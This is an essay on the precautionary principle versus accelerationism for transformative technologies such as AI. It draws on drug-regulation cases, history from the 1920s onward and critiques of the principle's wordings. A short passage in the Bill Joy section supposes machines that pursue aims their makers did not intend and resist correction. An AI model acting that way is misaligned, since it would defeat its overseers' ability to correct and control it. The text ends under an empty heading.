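# The precautionary principle and accelerationism as policies for transformative technologies

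## What are the two stances, and where do they disagree?

The precautionary principle and accelerationism are rival policies for new technologies whose effects nobody yet knows well. Under the precautionary principle, the possibility of serious harm can justify restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. Accelerationism, as a policy, is the view that societies should speed up technical progress, or at least not slow it, because delay has victims too. (Political philosophers also use the word in other senses.)

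The dispute is sharpest over transformative technologies, which people expect to change the whole economy or society, as electricity did and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may. In *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, Gardels describes the United States' approach to AI as "build first, regulate later" and Europe's as "regulate first, build later". Medicine has long had the same disagreement, on a smaller scale and with better records, and a new drug still in trials illustrates most of the issues.

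### Two default rules

Both stances are default rules for what to do about a technology while the evidence is incomplete. Precautionary policies restrict the technology until there is reassurance that it is safe, while accelerationist policies permit it until there is proof of harm.

The case for precaution grew partly out of past regulatory failures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because science had not proved the causal link. By the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

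On the other side, the best-known default is permissionless innovation. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who wrote a book about it, defined it in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) as the rule that society should generally permit experiments with new technologies and deal with problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. He compares it to the computer scientist Grace Hopper's saying that it is easier to ask forgiveness than permission. Some accelerationists want to do more than remove obstacles. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and says in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any deceleration of AI will cost lives.

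### A drug before its trials are complete

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs until the patient can't breathe well enough to live. *The rise and fall of glucocorticoids and immunosuppressants in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts median survival at two to three years. In September 2026 the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial of rentosertib, a treatment it found with the help of generative AI. Regulators usually base their approval decisions on these large, late-stage trials. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

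If both figures hold, more than half of the patients diagnosed today will die before pharmacies can sell rentosertib. Nobody knows yet whether the drug works or does harm that the smaller trials missed, so the wait could deprive some of these patients of a treatment that would have kept them alive, or protect them from a harmful one.

Lack of knowledge comes in degrees. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them, as with dice. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no meaningful probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds ignorance, where people don't know some of the possible outcomes. A drug can pass through all three. Before any human has taken it, researchers may not suspect which organ it will damage. Midway through the trials, they have a list of possible side effects and a rough idea of how common each is. After large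 trials and years of sale, they can give a rate for each, and ordinary cost-benefit calculation works reasonably well. The precautionary principle and accelerationism propose defaults for the period before such rates are known, and a transformative technology may spread through a whole economy before that period ends.

### Two ways to be wrong

A society can make a mistake by allowing a technology that turns out to be harmful or by restricting one that turns out to be harmless.

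| | The technology is harmless | The technology is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Society allows it** | Correct: people get the benefits | Missed hazard (type II error): people suffer the harm |
| **Society restricts it** | False alarm (type I error): people go without the benefits | Correct: people escape the harm |

The table sorts decisions by their outcome, which the person deciding cannot know in advance. It also simplifies, since most technologies help some people and hurt others, and restrictions range from warning labels to bans. For a drug, "harmless" has to mean safe and effective, because nobody loses much when a regulator holds back an ineffective one.

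The plain names are safer than the numbered labels, which often cause confusion. In statistics, a type I error means seeing an effect that is not there. If the effect is harm, a type I error is a false alarm. Drug statisticians test for benefit instead, so for them a type I error means approving a drug that does not work, and the labels are reversed.

With a given body of evidence, a regulator can reduce wrongful approvals only by increasing wrongful rejections, and vice versa. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) give the extreme example of an agency that never approves a bad drug because it rejects every drug. More evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and the technology must be either allowed or restricted by default in the meantime.

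The treatment of lung fibrosis offers an example of each mistake. The missed hazard was a combination of a steroid, the immune suppressant azathioprine and an antioxidant. Doctors believed that inflammation drove the disease, and in 1999 the American Thoracic Society recommended the combination, which became standard treatment. Tirelli, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis*, note that the use of such drugs was based largely on anecdotal experience, without controlled trials. A trial published in 2012 compared the combination with a placebo, and its safety board stopped that part of the study early. Wen and colleagues report that 11% of the treated patients had died, compared with 1% of those on placebo, and 29% had been hospitalised, compared with 8%. Some doctors remained sceptical because the numbers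 of deaths were small, eight against one. However, *Historical eye on IPF*, a later study of patient records, also found higher mortality among patients on immune suppressants, mostly azathioprine with steroids.

The other mistake concerned pirfenidone, a drug that slows the scarring. Japan approved it in 2008, according to *Pirfenidone for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Two further trials, in Australia, Europe and North America, then gave conflicting results. In one, patients' lung capacity fell by 8.0% on the drug and 12.4% on placebo. In the other, it fell by 9.0% and 9.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Europe licensed the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the trials inconclusive, according to *Management of patients with fibrosing interstitial lung diseases*, and waited for another study, of 555 patients, published in 2014, before approving it.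 That study found a clear benefit, with the share of patients who died or lost at least ten percentage points of lung capacity 47.9% lower on the drug. Tirelli and colleagues report that the pooled trials also favour the drug on mortality.

So some Americans who died during the wait would probably have lived longer with pirfenidone. The FDA had reason to doubt the drug, since one of the two trials had failed. A defensible decision can still result in a false alarm or a missed hazard.

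Both errors killed people. The trial records identify the eight patients who died on the three-drug combination, but no record identifies an American whom pirfenidone would have saved. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a polemic against the agency, builds its argument on this difference. A child injured by an approved drug appears on television with grieving parents, while the parents of a child who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never learn that the drug existed. Officials respond to the blame they can expect. In 1974 the FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, quoted by Williams in *A killer agency*, said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise approvals were too frequent to count. In *Deadly Overcaution*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favours light regulation,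 asks of every approval of a life-saving drug, "how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act?"

The two kinds of error do attract different blame, but how fast an error comes to light depends more on whether anybody has a reason to pay for a proper comparison than on which kind of error it is. The critics therefore go too far when they add that missed hazards tend to correct themselves and false alarms do not. Patients on the three-drug combination died of what looked like their disease, so their doctors had no visible victims to react to. The trial that exposed the harm came thirteen years after the recommendation, and some doctors went on prescribing such drugs even then. The refusal of pirfenidone ended sooner because the company that owned the drug had a commercial reason to run another trial.

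### Who must prove what, and how well

The burden of proof is on the developer if they must show that a technology is safe, and on the objector if they must show that it is dangerous. The standard of proof is how convincing the case must be. People often argue about the burden when they disagree about the standard. For example, the company behind the drug pirfenidone had to prove its case in both Europe and the United States, but only one of the two regulators was satisfied by the same two trials.

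Opponents of precaution often describe it as setting an impossibly high standard. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours free markets, defines the precautionary principle as the belief that developers must first show that an innovation will cause no harm of any kind, including harm to norms or traditions. No drug could meet that standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the demand for absolute certainty as a common misreading. The usual idea is that developers must show safety up to some threshold, which still has to be chosen. Thierer similarly complains that critics misrepresent permissionless innovation, since hardly any of its advocates want to abolish existing laws or agencies.

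Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's risks. A company that must show its product is safe before selling it has a reason to run trials, while a company whose product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to investigate.

A harm is irreversible when no later action can undo it. A regulator can quickly withdraw rentosertib, but it cannot restore a scarred lung or revive a patient, whether the patient died from a drug or while waiting for one. The health system survives both approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one, and can do better next time. Ruin is a loss from which no recovery is possible, such as human extinction, so it leaves no chance to apply what was learned.

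### Weak forms, strong forms and mixtures

Both stances cover a range of positions. According to *Precautions & nature*, the precautionary principle has at least twenty incompatible definitions, from versions no reasonable person could reject to very demanding ones. In the weak form, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. In the strong form, society should restrict an activity that threatens harm until its proponents show that it is safe enough. Accelerationism also ranges from Thierer's view that restrictions should be a last resort to Andreessen's view that a death is "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but somebody blocked that AI.

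The weak forms of the two stances are compatible. Someone can hold that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat and also that most experiments should go ahead without a permit. Even well-known partisans hold mixtures of the two. In an interview with Jared Meyer, Thierer used a new drug as an example of his exception for serious harm. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, puts the burden of proof on those who propose a risky action, but only where the harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, so his rule, unlike Thierer's exception, does not cover a drug that injures only the people who take it.

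Countries also mix the defaults. The United States requires proof before a drug can be sold, but according to a comparison from Portland State University, its regulatory process for genetically modified crops puts the burden of proof on those who allege harm.

### Four disagreements

People who choose different defaults usually disagree about at least one of four things.

1. How likely the harm is, and how large. The number of people who take a drug limits the damage it can do. For AI there may be no such limit. Many experts think a catastrophe possible without being able to give confident odds, and nearly all expect large benefits, a combination that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Ethics Unwrapped quotes, counts among the most difficult cases. Thierer wants policy to rest on evidence of concrete harm and to set worst-case hypotheticals aside. His opponents answer that for some harms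 the first concrete evidence would be the disaster.

2. Whether the harm can be undone. If a society can recall a technology, allowing it is a trial run. If it cannot, the first decision may be the last one it gets to make. The accelerationist reply is that nobody can give back the years lost to a delay either.

3. Whether knowledge comes from waiting or from use. Thierer stresses trial and error. Defenders of precaution would rather have the tests before the release. The lung-fibrosis record gives a little to both, since researchers learned the truth about the three-drug combination from patients who took it, but only once there was a placebo group for comparison; years of ordinary prescribing had not revealed it. A technology that changes a whole society at once has no placebo group.

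4. Whose losses count. A patient with two years to live may gladly accept odds that a healthy regulator would refuse, and Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that people dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company that fears lawsuits. With transformative technologies the circle widens to people who will never use the technology and to generations not yet born, who may inherit the benefits or the damage and have no say in the choice.

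## How has the argument been framed since the 1920s?

People were already arguing in the 1920s about whether science should slow down, and much of what the two sides now say about AI was in print by 1930. The precautionary principle took its name later, from German environmental policy of the 1970s, and in 1979 the philosopher Hans Jonas published a book that many of its defenders cite.

### Cultural lag

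The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the argument a theory in *Social Change* (1922). Godin (2010) explains in *Innovation Without the Word* that Ogburn divided culture into a material part, such as tools and machines, and an "adaptive" part, such as laws, families and governments. A cultural lag occurs when one of two connected parts of a culture changes earlier or further than the other, so that they fit together less well than before. For example, fast steel machinery injured factory workers for decades before American states made employers compensate them. In a 1924 review of *Social Change*, Floyd Allport cited the move from farms to factories, which upset family life until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws arrived.

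Ogburn expected such lags to multiply. An invention combines things that already exist, so a larger stock of inventions allows more combinations, and he compared the growth to compound interest. He also thought that most inventions would come whether or not a particular inventor did the work. With a colleague he listed 148 inventions and discoveries as evidence that people often hit on the same thing independently. If Newton had died young, Leibniz would still have produced the calculus. People now argue in much the same way that a rival will build whatever a cautious AI company declines to build.

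Ogburn feared maladjustment more than catastrophe, and he did not want to stop new technology. He wanted "social inventions", such as social insurance and the League of Nations, to catch up with it, and he trusted experts with good statistics to identify the gaps. Identifying them was the weak point of his theory, since he admitted that he could not measure lags well, partly because the adaptive culture was hard to define. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept as subjective, and it appealed to social scientists because it let them take sides while appearing impartial. Anyone who says today that the law has fallen behind AI likewise has to say which law is missing and why it would be an improvement.

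### Haldane's hopes and Russell's doubts

In February 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society, and published it that year as *Daedalus, or, Science and the Future*. He began with his memories of the First World War and asked whether humanity had released a force that would destroy it. He also recalled the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's vision of machines eventually replacing humans as masters of the planet. He still favored continuing scientific development. He wrote that people had greeted every great invention as an insult to some god, and that applied science tends to magnify injustices until they become intolerable and ordinary people end them.

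The philosopher Bertrand Russell agreed about what science could do, but not about who would use it. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) feared that it would "promote the power of dominant groups, rather than to make men happy". He thought people's collective passions were mainly evil and that the strongest was hatred of other groups, so anything that gave those passions more power was, for the present, bad. His only solid hope was that one power, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and gradually turn its rule into a world government, though he also wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

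Haldane's case depends on the injured having time to react, which they did with factory accidents but may not with a weapon that destroys a city in a day. Russell feared that dominant groups would misuse science, but his remedy relies on a single dominant group, which could misuse it too. Both problems also apply to proposals that one trustworthy country or company should reach advanced AI first.

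### A ten-year holiday for science

On 4 September 1927 Edward Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon, preached in Leeds, where the British Association for the Advancement of Science was meeting. He suggested that human happiness would not necessarily suffer if "every physical and chemical laboratory were closed" for ten years and the scientists spent their energy on "recovering the lost art of getting on together". The Auckland newspaper report *Bishop's Hint to Scientists* (1927) adds that he thought people could live very happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further.

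He did not say who would close the laboratories. According to The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927), he excluded all physiological research from the holiday, an exception that many retellings leave out. The exception makes his proposal harder to caricature, since the most obvious victims of a halt in science would be people waiting for a cure.

The replies were mostly short. The association's president, Sir Arthur Keith, had just defended Darwin in an address and took the sermon as an attack on it, although *The Spectator* noted that the bishop had not mentioned Darwinism. In the Auckland *Sun*'s *No Rest* (1927), Keith said of the Church, "It does not realise that we cannot rest," and added, "Nothing can rest." The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who had been alarmed by trains going 40 miles an hour. The *New York Times*, quoted in TIME's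 *At Leeds* (1927), doubted that the bishop could have been serious.

Lodge's joke is an argument from past false alarms. Accelerationists still often use this argument, and it has some force against people who object to every novelty. But Burroughs had said that human nature could not yet safely use the power that science kept adding, not that any particular machine would do harm. His claim was defensible thirteen years after the outbreak of the First World War. The Spectator called the holiday impractical but the idea behind it "highly respectable", and no laboratories closed.

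The American physicist Robert Millikan gave the fullest defence of science in an address printed as *Science Will Save Mankind* (1930). He claimed that every scientific advance finds ten times as many peaceful uses as destructive ones, that science was abolishing war, and that only science could keep food supplies in step with population. Halting research would therefore harm people too. Some scientists had themselves charged that research into the atom was giving children matches to play with. Millikan replied that new evidence made it "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of atomic energy to tap, and that the Creator had made the earth "fool-proof" against physical destruction by humans.

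The discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 showed that Millikan was wrong about energy from atoms. So far he has been right that people could not use it to destroy the planet, but physicists on the American bomb project calculated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere before they tested a bomb.

### Machines and unemployment

After the crash of 1929, the complaint against science became largely economic. *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's* (Kevles, 1978) describes how clergymen and other humanists revived the bishop's proposal for a moratorium, which now won more attention than it had in 1927. The writer Stuart Chase told a New York club that talking pictures had put ten thousand cinema musicians out of work. William Green, the head of the American Federation of Labor, argued that new industries had absorbed workers displaced by machines in the 1920s,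 but that no such industries existed now. President Hoover's committee on social trends, with Ogburn as its research director, warned in 1933 of "grave maladjustments" unless social invention sped up or mechanical invention slowed down.

Howard Scott, leader of the Technocracy movement, shared the fear but drew the opposite conclusion. He said machines would cause permanent unemployment under capitalism, so technicians should run the economy and value goods by the energy needed to make them. He promised a sixteen-hour work week and ten times the living standard of 1929. The movement was briefly fashionable among bankers and editors, but Scott's figures did not hold up when examined. Among other flaws, his theory ignored the plight of agriculture.

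Others doubted that machines were to blame. Millikan told life insurance executives that unemployment came from overproduction after the war, according to TIME's *Science: Jobs & Energy* (1930). Ogburn conceded in a 1933 pamphlet that machines threw many people out of work, but argued that they also created jobs and had made everyone better off in the long run. In *Technology and Livelihood*, Fledderus and Van Kleeck (1944) found that employment grew more slowly than production in the recovery after 1933, which is consistent with the fear that machines were replacing workers. War production then ended mass unemployment without anyone slowing the machines, so weak demand had probably been the larger cause. Green's argument was still reasonable. It depends on whether new industries need human workers, which they did in the 1940s but might not if a technology could do the new jobs as well.

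Science slowed down in the Depression, mainly for lack of money. Kevles reports that Congress cut the budgets of federal scientific agencies by an average of 12.5%, and that General Electric had dismissed about half of its laboratory staff by 1933. One cut, however, was deliberate policy. The Rockefeller Foundation, a leading funder of American research, moved its support from physics and chemistry to biology and the social sciences. Raymond Fosdick, who became its president in 1936, explained that people feared the physical sciences had outrun humanity's capacity to absorb them. Even Millikan could not get Rockefeller money for his cosmic ray research. This was the nearest anyone came to carrying out the bishop's plan, which also exempted the life sciences, and it required only a funding decision by the foundation's trustees.

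### Planning for inventions

Ogburn put the theory into practice when he directed the research for *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a government report. According to TIME's *Whither Technology?* (1937), President Roosevelt took the 450,000-word report on a weekend cruise and approved it.

The central argument was that inventions spread slowly enough for governments to prepare. A newspaper summary, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, gives the committee's figures for nineteen useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, they took 24 years to go from the first working model or patent to practical use, another 14 to reach commercial success and 12 more to reach important use, or about fifty years in all. A government that watched inventions at the model stage would therefore have decades to act. The committee recommended a permanent planning board, science committees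 in every federal department and a review of the patent system. It also named thirteen inventions for immediate study. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* lists them, including television, plastics, air conditioning and a mechanical cotton picker that might displace millions of field workers.

Several of these were good choices. Mechanical pickers took over the southern cotton harvest after the war, while millions of black southerners moved to northern and western cities, although historians disagree about how much the machines caused the migration. But Congress abolished the national planning board in 1943. The thirteen inventions also did not include atomic energy. Physicists discovered fission the year after the report came out, and less than seven years later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Fifty years was an average for inventions that spread through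 ordinary markets, and it was no guide to how quickly a government could develop and use a technology.

Forecasting has also proved harder than the committee hoped. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves, and expertise in the relevant field made no difference. This is a problem for planners, and equally for anyone who promises that a technology's benefits will outweigh its harms.

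### The bomb and its rivals

In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the bomb project, sent the US government a report named after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They feared a nuclear arms race and hoped for international control. They argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, because other countries knew the basic physics, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any agreement required. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from the United Nations. The government's scientific advisers replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and on 6 August an American crew bombed Hiroshima.

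A year later the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspection afterwards, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of 1946, the plan failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians still argue about whether either government expected an agreement.

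In 1927 the argument was between scientists and their critics at home. From 1945 governments also had to consider that a foreign rival might keep going if they stopped, and Keith's "we cannot rest" took on a military meaning. In the late 1940s Russell suggested that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

### An office for advice

The US Congress returned to Ogburn's programme in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Legislators had been voting on supersonic airliners, pollution and missile defence with little expert advice beyond what the executive branch and industry gave them. The OTA was meant to give them better information. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, and it could not ban or delay anything. It produced about 750 reports before a new Republican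 majority, looking for savings, closed it in 1995. Machine Design's *Social networking to boost US science and technology* counts eighteen European assessment agencies that carried on, some of which involved ordinary citizens as well as experts.

A volume from the National Academies contains the more basic objection that nobody can "mastermind" a modern technological society, because millions of people make the decisions that matter. On this view, knowledge about technology has to spread widely and cannot sit in one department. This is a persuasive argument against central control, and advocates of permissionless innovation make a similar one. It is weaker against the OTA, which only published advice, and some of that advice reached those millions of people. The OTA's influence is hard to judge because its advice spread this way.

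### The biologists' pause

The best-known voluntary halt came in the life sciences, which both the bishop and the Rockefeller trustees had spared. By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a bacterium carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution in a third kind, with ordinary animal DNA, and proposed no limits on other biological research.

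As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions to match the estimated danger. These included sealed cabinets, filtered air and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The general pause had lasted about seven months, although many American researchers waited for the detailed rules that the National Institutes of Health issued in June 1976. From 1979 the agency relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

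Since no disaster followed, some biologists later called the affair a false alarm. If it was one, it did little harm, and nobody could have known that in 1974. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and hardly any industry yet existed that could lose money. The scientists also set the agenda, and they left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering humans. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied with that, and in 1976 it halted the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until a panel of local residents had studied it and recommended that it go ahead with extra safeguards.

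### Bill Joy and machines with aims of their own

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. He warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics. Joy argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, but these technologies might need little more than knowledge, so small groups could misuse them. Their products might also copy themselves, so a single release could spread without limit. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%. Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous lines of research, with inspections and an oath for scientists.

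Some people already feared that technology could cause human extinction. Kevles recounts that by 1919 the chemist Frederick Soddy had been warning that science might soon destroy mankind, by which he meant that people would use atomic weapons to do it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers exterminate the human race themselves. Winston Churchill mentioned the play in a 1931 essay, excerpted in Futility Closet's *Fifty Years Hence* (2011), and thought that "the production of such beings may well be possible within fifty years". Yet nobody in the quarrel over the bishop's sermon seems to have wanted laboratories closed for fear of extinction.

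The fear became an argument after the invention of the computer. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers had given it but did not really want, and act too fast for them to intervene. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. Ogburn had compared the growth of invention to compound interest, but that growth needed human inventors at every step, which put some limit on its rate.

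Burroughs and Ogburn thought the trouble lay in people and their institutions, so a delay would give time to improve those. But if a machine may pursue aims its makers did not intend and resist correction, somebody must also use the delay to learn how to control it. It is unclear whether anyone can do that without building the machine.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, replied to Joy in 2000 that he had left society out of his forecast. They noted that public opposition had already slowed nuclear power and genetically modified food. They also thought intelligent robots were a long way off, a prediction that has held up poorly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, accepted narrow limits on particular dangers but said a broad ban would deny treatments to the sick, require a totalitarian state to enforce it and drive the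 work underground. The physicist Freeman Dyson objected in 2003 that Joy had overlooked how well biologists had regulated themselves, at Asilomar and elsewhere.

Kurzweil's point about enforcement is the most damaging, because Joy's own premise supports it. If a small group needs only knowledge to make something terrible, no inspector can find every group. The premise fits the most advanced AI less well, because training it takes enormous data centres, which, like the uranium plants in Baruch's plan, are harder to hide than a workshop. The open letter of March 2023 was more like Berg's request than Joy's. It called for a pause of at least six months, and only in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which very few companies could build.

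## What does the precautionary principle require?

The precautionary principle began in environmental policy, in a fairly moderate form. Its weak and strong forms come from particular documents with different requirements.

### Foresight in West Germany

In the 1970s, West German officials wanted to address damage to forests and pollution in the North Sea without waiting for scientists to trace every harm to its cause. They called their approach *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or the foresight principle. A legal overview titled *Precautionary Principle* finds it in the German Clean Air Act of 1974. This early version had limits that critics often say the principle lacks. It applied to threats of serious or irreversible harm, and officials had to consider costs and benefits and keep each measure proportionate to the hazard.

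Hans Jonas defended the idea philosophically in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that older ethics dealt with neighbours and the near future because people could not affect much else. Modern technology affects generations not yet born, in ways nobody can predict well. Jonas therefore proposed a "heuristic of fear": when forecasts conflict, decision-makers should give more weight to the worse one. Technology moves in larger steps than evolution, which can survive many mistakes, and so leaves less time for correction. Technologies also gather momentum, so people who choose freely at the start may be unable to turn back later. Jonas thought a leader may risk a great deal to avert a terrible evil, but nobody may risk humanity's existence for a great good, because people can live without that good. Accelerationists would answer that technology can also avert evils, such as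 disease and early death.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, from the ethicists John Harris and Søren Holm, that people who always discount good news end up with false beliefs, which also do harm. Defenders of Jonas's idea reply that research and regulation have different aims. A toxicologist should try to find the truth, but a regulator setting an exposure limit may lean towards safety. Regulators usually take a dose that animals tolerated and divide it by 100, without believing that humans are a hundred times as sensitive. Fear is easier to defend as this kind of safety margin than as a way of forming beliefs.

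### Four wordings

The economist Alan Randall reduces the principle to a formula with three blanks. If there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, society should use a remedy more potent than R. The well-known wordings of the principle fill in E, T and R very differently.

Representatives of eight European countries and a member of the European Commission met in London on 24 and 25 November 1987, according to OSPAR's *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987). The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 4* (1999) reproduces their declaration, which covered only the North Sea and one class of pollutants. In it, they accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before anyone had established a causal link "by absolutely clear scientific evidence".

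Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, covers the whole environment. It is the standard statement of the weak form of the precautionary principle. It requires only cost-effective measures, so a government can still reject one that costs too much. In the same year, the Maastricht Treaty made the precautionary principle a basis of European environmental policy.

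In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* says they thought existing rules, particularly those based on risk assessment, had failed to protect people and nature. They wanted precaution in "all human endeavors". Their wording calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. They also wanted an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including no action.

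Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, went further in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (Blackwelder 2002, in *Cloning*). He wanted to prevent activities that risk significant damage, when the nature or likelihood of that damage is uncertain, "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

| Wording | Harm | Evidence that triggers it | Measure | Burden of proof | Cost |
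|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea, 1987 | Possible damage from the most dangerous substances | Less than absolutely clear proof of a causal link | Possible controls on what enters the sea | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | No postponement of cost-effective measures | Not mentioned | Measures must be cost-effective |
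| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causal links are unproven | Precautionary measures of an unspecified kind | On the proponent | Not mentioned |
| Blackwelder, 2002 | Significant damage to others or to future generations | A risk of uncertain nature or likelihood | Prevention of the activity | On the proponent, who must show that no damage will occur | Not mentioned |

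The Wingspread wording shifts the burden of proof but doesn't specify the standard of proof, so a regulator could apply it as drug regulators do, by asking for good trials. Blackwelder's wording requires certainty, which is impossible to provide and is more than a criminal court needs to convict. Critics often attribute this standard to the principle as a whole.

### Risks on both sides

Critics say the weak form is trivial and the strong form is incoherent. Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

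Regulators waited for proof about asbestos, which counts against the claim that the weak form is trivial because no reasonable person waits for complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel adds that even the weak form limits how governments may decide. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities. If nobody can supply them, a government that refuses to act until somebody does is using uncertainty as a reason for inaction. The weak form requires that government to find another method but doesn't specify which one.

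Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the strong form of the precautionary principle is incoherent because it forbids every option, including inaction. He takes this form to require regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. His examples include drug trials, which can lead to deaths as well as save lives, and a ban on nuclear power, which may lead a country to burn more coal.

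Sunstein gives the example of a proposal to cut the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. But costly regulation also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. At those rates, the new limit would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. He does not vouch for any of these figures, but a plausible risk is enough to trigger the strong form of the principle, so it both requires the stricter limit and forbids it.

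Randall replies that Sunstein has picked an unusual version, in which any risk triggers the principle and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions mention serious harm, and in many historical cases either acting or not acting carried most of the risk. This reply defends Rio well but works poorly for Wingspread, which applies to any threat of harm.

Other defenders would apply the principle only when the evidence of harm reaches a minimum level. As Steel points out, this does not help when the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm also reaches that level. A government could escape the contradiction by counting only the harms of new activities, but it would then favour coal plants over reactors merely because the coal plants came first. Sunstein's objection succeeds against any version of the principle that examines one danger at a time, but a version can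 survive it by applying the same test to the restriction as to the technology.

### Far-fetched catastrophes

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson criticized versions of the principle in which any possible catastrophe, however unlikely, justifies a remedy. He compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because a possible eternity in heaven outweighs anything they give up on earth. But one can also imagine a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, one can always imagine a precaution ending in disaster. An emissions treaty might cause a depression, and the depression might cause a nuclear war. If a possible catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy, the principle both requires the treaty and forbids it.

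Some serious proposals are open to this objection. In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. Almost every option has some chance of such an outcome, so the rule may leave nothing to choose from.

The usual answer is that the threat must be credible. According to Hopster, all scholars of the principle seem to agree that it covers realistic possibilities, not far-fetched fantasies. The philosopher David Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability. A threat is plausible if it fits accepted science, has precedents or follows from a good explanation, even if people think it very unlikely. This test deals with Manson's treaty example but works less well for a new technology, which may have no close precedent.

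### A proof of inconsistency

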